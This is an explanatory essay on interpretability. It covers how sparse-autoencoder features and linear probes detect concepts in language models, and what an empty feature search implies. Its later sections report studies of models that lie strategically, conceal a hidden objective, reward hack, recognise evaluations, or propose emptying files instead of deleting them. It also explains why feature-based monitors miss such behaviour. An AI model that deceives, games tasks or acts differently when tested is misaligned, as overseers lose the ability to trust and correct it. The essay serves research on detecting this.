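One feature separated Italian examples from others with a score of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it, while testing every feature against labelled examples found it. A probe can therefore help find a feature with a bad label, as well as reveal that a feature is missing.

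### Features that work in one setting

A similar problem appears with the more abstract concept of whether a question can be answered from the information given. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for this concept in Gemma 2 dictionaries with 131,000 features. They selected the best single features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, then tested them on other kinds of question.

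In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the best features at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, against about 0.9 for probes on raw activations. Outside SQuAD, neither method was reliable. Several features and the probe did well on equations in which a variable might be undefined, and a few features matched the probe on another set of reading questions. On questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, some features did well while the probe did badly. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, features ranged from almost random to better than the probe.

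At layer 20, the researchers found good features for three of the other datasets, but these were not the ones that did best on SQuAD. Adding features to the probe improved its accuracy on SQuAD, but the probe did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The dictionary had useful features, but the usual method of ranking features on one dataset selected the wrong ones.

The researchers also tried some SAEs for Llama 3 and found no features for answerability, but they couldn't tell from this whether the model lacked the concept. Their linear probe sometimes failed where a feature succeeded, so probes aren't always better than features.

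### Correlates and control tasks

A probe can score well without detecting the concept its labels name. In an early version of the DeepMind data, the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless ones contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two sets, and then matched the sets' formatting. Without the SAE, the raw-activation probe might have learned the wrong concept, so the final comparison slightly favors that probe.

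In another case, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature, labelled as mathematical or programming notation, separated articles on three different news topics with scores of about 0.99. They attributed this to the length of the texts.

A probe can also memorise. In a space with several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on a thousand examples, including random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example of why this is useful. A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb simply by recognising the word, without any information about its role in the sentence. In the control version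 "walk" might always count as an adjective, so a probe that does well has learned to recognise words. The measure of interest is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success could come from recognising words. A probe that gets 93% and 65% is less accurate on the real task, but its selectivity of 28 points makes it better evidence that the model represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

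*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Part of that accuracy therefore comes from the activations, although the inventors of control tasks reasoned that only the probe itself could learn a random labelling. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random label makes the task unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best solution to the task is pure memorisation.

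For missing concepts, the more important limit is that a control task doesn't reveal when a probe has learned a correlate, such as the question mark, instead of the concept. Random labels are unrelated to question marks, so a probe that detects question marks would do well on the real task and badly on the control, giving it high selectivity. Testing on examples that break the correlation is the better check.

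For Camden, that could mean training the probe on some of the landmark passages described earlier and testing it on the others. The DeepMind probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks in a test of this type, which is stronger evidence than any score on familiar prompts.

### Would a perfect dictionary pass?

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their results, argued that ordinary probes could beat even an ideal SAE, one whose features matched the model's own concepts exactly and which had no reconstruction error. A human category might be a mixture of too many of those concepts for a probe on 16 features to capture. Or the model might not represent the category at the layer under study, but an ordinary probe could still do fairly well by combining many weak clues.

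Someone agreed in reply that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery, and that testing several layers would be fairer. However, they doubted that extra layers would change much.

Samuel Marks made a related objection to the DeepMind study, arguing that probes on a few features don't test whether a dictionary is complete, because even a complete dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better than dense ones. One of the study's authors answered that a useful method should work on tasks people care about, and that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the SAE is bad at learning it.

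In the same discussion, another commenter imagined that the model has a concept of "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the human idea of harmful intent 98% of the time. An SAE that found this concept would be working correctly but would still score lower than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a category that people have defined.

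These objections weaken the evidence from a gap between a dense probe and a single feature. The gap shows that no single feature matches the *labels*, but not that the dictionary misses one of the model's own concepts. The objections matter less for the reconstruction probe, because if an SAE had no reconstruction error, the probe would perform as well on the reconstructions as on the original activations, however strange the SAE's features were.

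### Readable but not used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for whether a statement is true. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

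They then ranked the features of a 16,384-feature SAE in two ways. One ranking used the alignment of each feature's direction with the probe's, w · dᵢ. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in the feature would alter that preference. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common. Chance alone would give fewer than one, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

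To test this, they removed sets of features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped. The table shows averages over five runs.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation strength | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
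| 16 random features | 0.8% |

In this case, the probe had found a direction that the model uses, but the features most aligned with the probe were mostly the wrong ones to explain it. Choosing features by how strongly they activate as well as by their direction nearly made up the difference.

Removing the features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", so it did not make the model more honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, and the gap could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

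The same experiment is useful after an empty search. If a probe succeeds and removing its direction changes the model's behaviour, the dictionary lacks a feature for information the model uses. If removing it changes nothing, the information may be a by-product of other computations. Training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations does not separate these two cases.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

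A probe, unlike an SAE, also needs someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on this basis. They argue that the negative results all concern known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, while the positive results concern concepts that the researchers could not have specified beforehand.

They don't find the negative results surprising. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that already has labels should do better with the original. For discovery, an SAE offers a list of candidate concepts to choose from, which a probe can't. In one of their examples, Movva and others used SAE features to find which qualities of a headline predict how many people click on it. In another, Jack Lindsey and others found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before a model wrote a line of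 verse ending in that word, a sign that it had planned the rhyme.

They add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature suggests that headlines about some subject attract more clicks, researchers can test this by labeling the headlines directly, without using the feature again. In detection, by contrast, every headline the feature misses is an error.

This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs just because probes beat them at classification, but it applies only to concepts the dictionary finds. A concept with no feature never appears on the list of candidates, so there is nothing to check. Peng and colleagues also say that SAEs may still be useful for known concepts, and cite some recent positive results.

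Marks sees value in features in a middle case, where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that tells users what they believe may give the same answers on every available example as a model that tells them what it believes itself, so labels can't separate the two. A probe trained on such labels could learn either, while features might let a researcher tell them apart. Another commenter doubted this would happen often, since anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could use it to make better data.

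Ordinary probes can also reveal unexpected patterns in data. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE's punctuation feature to discover that, in a dataset for telling human writing from a chatbot's, the chatbot's texts more often ended with a full stop. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the places where it was most active also pointed to punctuation. The SAE made the pattern quicker to see. The researchers also thought SAEs would have an advantage when a misleading pattern was only the second or third most important clue, because a probe combines all its clues into one direction, while an SAE lists them as separate features.

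## What does an empty dictionary search show about whether the model represents a concept?

A probe can find information about a concept in a model's activations even when the dictionary has no feature for it, so an empty search never proves that the model lacks the concept. An empty search can still be evidence that the concept is missing, but its strength depends on what "represents" means and on how often the same search succeeds for concepts the model represents.

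### Three meanings of "represents"

People use the word for at least three different things:

- **The concept is readable.** Someone can train a probe that recovers it from the activations.
- **The concept has its own direction.** The activations move along one particular direction when the concept is present, and rarely otherwise.
- **The model uses the concept.** Changing the part of the activation that carries it changes what the model does.

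An empty search most directly tests whether the concept has its own direction, because SAE features are directions. Even then, it covers only one layer and only directions strong and frequent enough for the SAE to learn features for them.

An empty search is much weaker evidence about whether the concept is readable. In the New York City example, a probe could identify the city from two general features together, although neither was a New York City feature. Deception may be a real example. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes to detect deception from the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, using either SAE features from a single layer or raw activations. On most datasets, the features did about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse. The paper concluded that the SAE preserved the signals of deception without making them easier to separate. That result would hold even if no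 single feature could be labeled "deception".

An empty search also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept, because searching a dictionary doesn't change anything in the model. The web-text SAE for Qwen1.5 had no clear feature for the end of a harmful request, although researchers already knew of a direction that strongly influenced whether such models refused.

The calculations below use "represents" in the sense of having a direction of its own, except where they say otherwise.

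### How much an absence counts

A slogan popular among statisticians holds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that this can't be literally true, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to him, puts the argument in one line:

P(e | h) > P(e | not h) if and only if P(not e | h) < P(not e | not h)

If finding a feature for a concept would be evidence that the model represents it, then failing to find one must be at least some evidence that it doesn't. For example, if a deception feature would support the claim that a model represents deception, an empty search for one must count against that claim to some degree.

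The degree depends on two numbers. One is the recall r, the chance that the search finds a feature if the model represents the concept. The other is the rate of false finds q, the chance that it returns a matching feature if the model does not. By Bayes' rule, an empty search changes the odds that the model represents the concept as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − q)

If the chance that the model represents the concept is even before the search, the starting odds are 1, and if there are no false finds, q is 0. With a recall of 0.6, the figure for the London boroughs, an empty search lowers the odds to 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The table also gives results for two other starting probabilities.

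| Recall of the search | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

An empty search with a recall of 0.05 barely changes any starting estimate of whether the model represents the concept. With a recall of 0.95, it is strong evidence that the model doesn't, but someone who was 90% sure beforehand that it did should still give that almost a one-in-three chance. For the boroughs, the starting probability was far higher than 50%, at least if "represents" includes knowing about them, since Claude could list them all. If it was 99%, an empty search with a recall of 0.6 lowers it only to about 98%.

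The figure of 0.6 is a better estimate of recall for concepts the model can talk about than for concepts that have their own direction. Templeton and colleagues counted a borough as known to the model because Claude could talk about it, and about 19 of the 32 boroughs had features. If six of the missing 13 had no direction of their own in the middle layer, the search would have found 19 of the 26 that had one, a recall of 73%. An empty search would then leave a 21% chance that a direction exists, instead of 29%.

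False matches make an empty search even weaker evidence that the model lacks a concept. A dictionary can contain a good feature for the word "deception" regardless of what the model has learned about deceiving, as the experiments with randomised models suggest. If a search with a recall of 0.6 also returned a match for 30% of the concepts the model lacked, an empty result would lower a 50% probability that the model represents the concept only to 36%. If the search returned matches equally often whether or not the model represented the concept, an empty result would not change that probability.

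Strevens asks why people can agree about what a find shows but not about what an absence shows. In his example, an expedition looks for fossils of a species intermediate between two others. Finding one would prove that the species existed, however unlikely the find was, because a species that never existed leaves no fossils. If the expedition finds none, everyone agrees that this is some evidence that the species never existed, but they disagree about how strong it is. Estimating the chance of missing a real species requires guesses about where it lived, what preyed on it, and whether the expedition dug in the right places. Strevens calls such evidence subjective, and reads the slogan as a claim that absence is typically not *objective* evidence.

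He points out that, on this view, a failed search is scientific evidence that something doesn't exist only if it covers every possible place. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and says that he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. With SAEs, a researcher can check every feature in a dictionary, but that shows only what the dictionary contains.

Another approach is to measure the chance that a search misses a concept the model represents, which requires knowing where searches go wrong. Matthew Brewer, writing about geology, argues that scientists are justified in treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence because doing so gives them a framework for investigating their auxiliary hypotheses. For an empty dictionary search, these hypotheses concern the dictionary, the prompts and the labels.

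### Where a search loses a concept

Strevens breaks a fossil find into three events: the species existed, one of its members became a fossil, and the expedition discovered it. A feature search has a similar structure. If the model represents the concept, the search succeeds only if training produced a feature for it, the feature is active on the searcher's prompts, and the searcher recognises it from its label or examples:

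recall = P(learned) × P(active on the prompts, if learned) × P(recognised, if active)

Moderate losses at each step can combine to make a search very poor. If the chances of success at the three steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the recall is 0.15, and an empty search lowers the probability that the model represents the concept only from 50% to 46%.

The recall also can't exceed the chance that training produced a feature for the concept. In this example, perfect prompts and labels would raise the recall to 0.5, and an empty search would still leave a 33% chance that the model represents the concept. Raising the recall further requires a different dictionary. If a second SAE missed concepts independently of the first, two searches with a recall of 0.6 each would both miss a represented concept 16% of the time, and two empty searches would leave a 14% chance that the model represents the concept.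 In practice, two dictionaries trained on the same text tend to miss the same rare concepts, so a second empty search lowers the chance by less than this.

Researchers usually label a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, which may show only a small and unusual part of what it does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review of the Claude study, argues this about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues had asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the feature's description fitted the text at different activation strengths, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. According to the review, the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge on the median text where it is active. The reviewer estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. Someone searching the labels for whatever the feature does the rest of the time would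 not find it.

A reply to the review points out that strong activations matter more to the model's predictions than weak ones, so counting all activations equally exaggerates the problem. But it also suggests that weak activations of several features with other names could together represent a concept such as deception and make the model deceptive. The reply notes some evidence against this suggestion from Anthropic's experiments with the feature for code errors.

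In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith describes using SAEs to study how a small Pythia model tracks whether a noun is singular or plural across a relative clause. Several features did this in the sentences he studied, but the dataset examples that activated them most strongly suggested more specific meanings. A search of the labels for "plural noun" could therefore have missed them.

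A search can come up empty because it covers the wrong layer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's SAE features under truthful and deceptive instructions and selected the two features per layer that differed most. At layer 16, one of these features was active almost only under truthful instructions. At layer 32, the corresponding feature was active under deceptive instructions but not truthful ones.

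A person who searched only layer 16 for a feature that activates during deception could easily find nothing, even though deception was detectable there because a truth feature was inactive. However, the two sets of prompts being compared contain different instructions, so some of the features may track the wording of the instruction rather than whether the model is deceiving anyone.

A search may come up empty because its prompts are unlike real use. Searching with text that mentions the concept works for Camden, since a model would represent Camden mainly when it is mentioned. But a passage about liars may activate different features than a reply in which the model itself misleads a user. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* describes a search closer to real use, based on 3,573 pairs of replies from a dataset built around a model with a hidden objective. Both replies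 in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other admits it.

Using the same prompt in each pair removes differences in topic between the prompts, but the replies still differ in wording. A feature for apologies or admissions would separate them even if it had nothing to do with a decision to conceal. Searches of this kind usually have better recall than searches that use text mentioning the concept, but also more false positives.

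### Measuring recall on known concepts

According to the review of the Claude study, the quantity that matters is the probability that the SAE finds a feature, given that the feature is important. A researcher can estimate this probability, called recall, by calibrating the search on concepts the model is already known to represent and counting how many it finds.

The calibration concepts have to resemble the target. They should be about as rare in the SAE's training text and about as strong in the activations as the target, since both affect whether a concept gets a feature. They should also be the same kind of concept, since a search that finds place names may do badly with motives. Both searches should use the same prompts and the same procedure for judging labels. Ideally, the person judging the labels doesn't know which concepts are for calibration.

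Suppose a researcher calibrates the search on 20 concepts and it finds 12. The estimated recall is 0.6, but with so few concepts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. If the chance that the model represents the target concept was 50% before the search, an empty search lowers it to somewhere between 16% and 39%. To show with 95% confidence that the recall is at least 0.95, the search would have to find 59 concepts out of 59.

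Confirming that a model represents the calibration concepts is difficult. A probe on raw activations is good evidence if removing its direction changes the model's behaviour. But this method selects concepts that people can define and label easily, which are also likely to be easy to recognise in a feature's examples. The measured recall would then be too high for a vaguer concept. Another option is to fine-tune a model to have a particular property and check whether the search finds it, as Kassem and colleagues did. This measures recall for changes made by fine-tuning, which may be easier or harder to find than concepts learned in pretraining.

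With artificial data, researchers know in advance which concepts are present. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, three of the four types of SAE recovered fewer than a tenth of the known concepts, not counting any further losses from prompts and labels. With a recall of 0.07, an empty search lowers the probability that the model represents a concept only from 50% to 48%.

Features from one dictionary can also serve as calibration concepts for another. The reviewer took 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues had listed for their smallest dictionary and found counterparts for seven of them among the features listed for the largest. "Villainous plots to take over the world", for example, had a counterpart in "Expressions of desire to seize power", but betrayal, phishing and secretly watching someone had none. The reviewer concluded that SAEs don't consistently find the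 same features, even important ones.

Taken as a recall, 7 out of 22 is 32%. But a commenter pointed out that the list for the largest dictionary was only a selection, and was 80% confident that someone with access to the full dictionary could find counterparts for at least some of the other 15. The reviewer agreed that the list might be incomplete, though the neat pairs on it seemed unlikely to come from random checking. Counting the other 15 as missing therefore relies on an empty search of a published list, and nobody had measured the recall of that search. The 32% probably understates the recall of a search of the whole dictionary.

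Frequency is the hardest property to match when choosing calibration concepts for a safety concept. Templeton and colleagues estimated how rare chemical elements were by counting their names, but counting the word "deceive" doesn't measure how often a text contains an act of deception. A language model could estimate this roughly by reading a sample of the SAE's training text and marking passages in which someone deceives someone else. The situation of interest may be much rarer, such as an AI assistant deceiving its user, and the calibration concepts would then have to be equally rare.

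### Are features the model's own units?

Some researchers would draw the stronger conclusion that a concept missing from the dictionary is not one of the model's basic concepts. This assumes that the model works by combining a fixed set of basic concepts, each with its own direction, and that SAE features are those concepts. If a sufficiently complete dictionary then had no feature for New York City, the model might still represent the city by combining other concepts, without having a basic concept for it.

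Smith calls the assumption behind this the strong feature hypothesis. He accepts a weak version, in which models represent many things as directions, and thinks the evidence for it is good. In the strong version, models represent everything as directions, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand by itself. Smith doubts both parts. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a model might devote a direction to something similar. That direction would correspond to nothing in the text, so a person reading the examples for its feature would struggle to name it.

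He also questions what counts as a basic concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and he sees no reason to expect a model to divide concepts the way people do. A wide enough SAE can also learn one feature for each item of its training data, so finding a feature in a very wide dictionary doesn't show that the model represents the concept as a unit.

His most important objection for empty searches is that a model may know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls such knowledge tacit. A chess player who always moves the knight correctly may have no stored statement of the rule, only habits that amount to following it. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations came out better. The preference would then be stored somewhere,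 but the reasons for it might not be.

Templeton and colleagues took the London boroughs missing from their dictionary as a sign that it was incomplete and that many more features remained to be found. Smith replies that this follows only if models must store facts as directions. If Claude's knowledge of some boroughs is tacit, no dictionary will ever have features for them, and an empty search doesn't show whether Claude knows them.

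Of the three Claude dictionaries, the larger ones had features for rarer concepts. This suggests that a gap in a small dictionary is often due to its size, at least for named things such as elements and cities. The pattern can't show whether the same holds for things the text doesn't name, such as a model's goals.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best recent case for basic units. The paper assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M atoms, and that the atoms can be worked out from the activation. It proves that the set of atoms is unique in a strong sense if the data include a rich enough variety of combinations. No other dictionary describes all the activations exactly with fewer active features, and a dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features on some inputs.

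They use an example about vocabulary to explain why such dictionaries favour separate atoms. A person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", and would use as many words as someone with separate words for "tree" and "pavement".

Their main theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms, as real ones are. The atoms are ranked from most to least common by the share of inputs on which each is active, and T(m) is the sum of the shares of all atoms after the m-th. A good dictionary of m features is guaranteed to recover any atom whose share is at least some constant C times T(m). It should therefore recover the most common atoms, and a larger dictionary should recover more.

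This guarantee is weak for rare concepts. If the share of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers roughly the √(m/C) most common atoms. For a dictionary of 131,072 features and C = 1, that is about 360 atoms. If the shares instead follow Zipf's law, as the Claude results loosely suggest, and there are ten times as many atoms as features, the guarantee doesn't cover even the most common atom. The dictionaries in the researchers' simulations recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem probably understates what SAEs recover.

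They tested the theory on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

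In one of their results, the smallest dictionary had a feature for text starting with the letter "a" that caught at least 88% of the cases starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent caught every "ah" but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as". The dictionary of 131,072 features again had a general feature, which caught at least 93% of each. Someone searching only the middle dictionary would have thought the model lacked the general concept.

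The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per input as the largest. They therefore suspect that feature splitting comes largely from too strict a limit on active features, and their theory predicts that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have this problem.

These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to treat a large dictionary as a list of parts. But they come from embedding models, and the researchers name the residual stream of a language model as a next step. Also, only about 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8%) matched between the two embedding models' dictionaries at a correlation of 0.7 or more.

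Even if the theory is correct, an empty search for a rare concept doesn't support a strong conclusion. The concept could be missing because it isn't an atom, or because it is an atom too uncommon for a dictionary of that size. To tell which, a researcher again needs the dictionary's recall for atoms of the same frequency. If Smith is right, even perfect recall for atoms wouldn't show whether the model represents the concept in some other form.

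### Deception, fear and awareness of being tested

Empty searches matter most for concepts such as deception, because people would like to be able to say that a model has no representation of deceiving its users. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, for power-seeking and for "treacherous turns", in which someone who seemed cooperative turns on others. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model may have a feature for lying only because its training data included many novels. The warning also applies to empty searches, since a model might still lie even if a search finds no such feature.

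Published searches mostly report what they found. Searches that find nothing are probably harder to publish, so the literature gives little idea of how often they happen. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), one of the few reports of failure, describes an attempt to detect and control lying with features that already had labels about deception. These features failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The researchers suggested that the automatic labels capture the relevant activity poorly, or that strategic deception comes from computation spread across many features. They didn't conclude that the models lacked a representation of deception.

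An insider trading test in the same paper gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers sorted a model's responses by whether it made an illegal trade, found the trade without making it, or refused, then looked for the features whose activity differed most between the groups. This worked in two dictionaries with about 65,000 features each, even though one had no labels. However, the task was different, and the features may reflect differences in the responses other than deception, such as the wording of a refusal.

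A search can also fail because the searcher expects one feature where there are several. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports ten main features related to deception, which formed a connected cluster. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of one part of a model from its input. The features "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" each accounted for 60% of the input features in the circuit, compared with an average of 16% for the others.

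The researchers steered with these two features together and, as controls, with each of the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. Weakening the two features scored 100.0%, compared with an average of 45.8% for the control pairs, and strengthening them scored 17.3%, compared with 3.7%. Neither label contains the word "deception", so a rater might well have recorded these features as misses under the strict rule used for the boroughs, which requires one explanation to single out the concept.

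Anthropic has also used dictionaries to look for problems in a model's behaviour during training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), distress and awareness of being evaluated. An automated process sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which one of these features reached the 99th percentile of its activity. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

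The process flagged several episodes, but an unflagged transcript may still contain deception. If one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive and the features flagged 60% of those, a million transcripts would include 400 deceptive ones that went unflagged. A tool like this is good at finding examples, but it can't show that there are no others. Smith similarly distinguishes existence proofs, for which he thinks features may be perfectly useful, from exhaustive guarantees, which would require every representation that matters to be explicit and understandable.

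Awareness of being tested is an easier case, since models sometimes mention it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of this awareness. According to Tim Hua's summary, the model became more aware of evaluations during its later training, and SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often. The researchers then steered the model along these features.

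They were looking for changes during training as well as for a label that matched "this is a test of me". A search for such a label alone might have missed "AI safety". Ordinary text rarely describes an AI that suspects a test, but articles about AI safety are more common, so a dictionary trained on such text is more likely to have a feature for AI safety.

Anthropic also declined to conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 was unaware of a test just because it didn't mention one. In a system card passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company explains that in three families of extreme scenarios, which invite the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone, it often said it was being tested. Because the scenarios were so similar to one another, the researchers expected the model to be highly aware of the test even when it didn't say so, and therefore didn't trust the results.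 In terms of the earlier formula, the starting probability was high, and an absence of comments could hardly lower it because the method had modest recall, since a model needn't mention everything it has registered.

Mental concepts such as fear raise a further difficulty, because a search for "fear" could be meant to test either of two hypotheses. One is that the model represents fear as a subject, which it must do to understand a ghost story. The other is that the model itself can be in a state that works in some ways like fear, for instance by making it avoid a threat.

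Any capable language model almost certainly represents the concept of fear, so an empty search for it would mainly show that the search was faulty. To test whether the model itself has a state like fear, a searcher would need prompts that put the model in situations where it might have one, rather than passages about frightened people. The searcher would also have to check whether any feature found there changes the model's choices. The recall of such a search is unknown, because nobody has a set of models known to be afraid on which to calibrate it.

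Finding a matching feature would be ambiguous too. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same third-party notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It was active on words such as "dishonest" as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. This is equally compatible with a state resembling guilt and with a feature for text about wrongdoing that responds to the word "dishonest" wherever it appears. To tell these apart, a researcher could check whether the feature is active when the model takes the same shortcut without using moral vocabulary, and whether suppressing the feature makes the shortcut more common.
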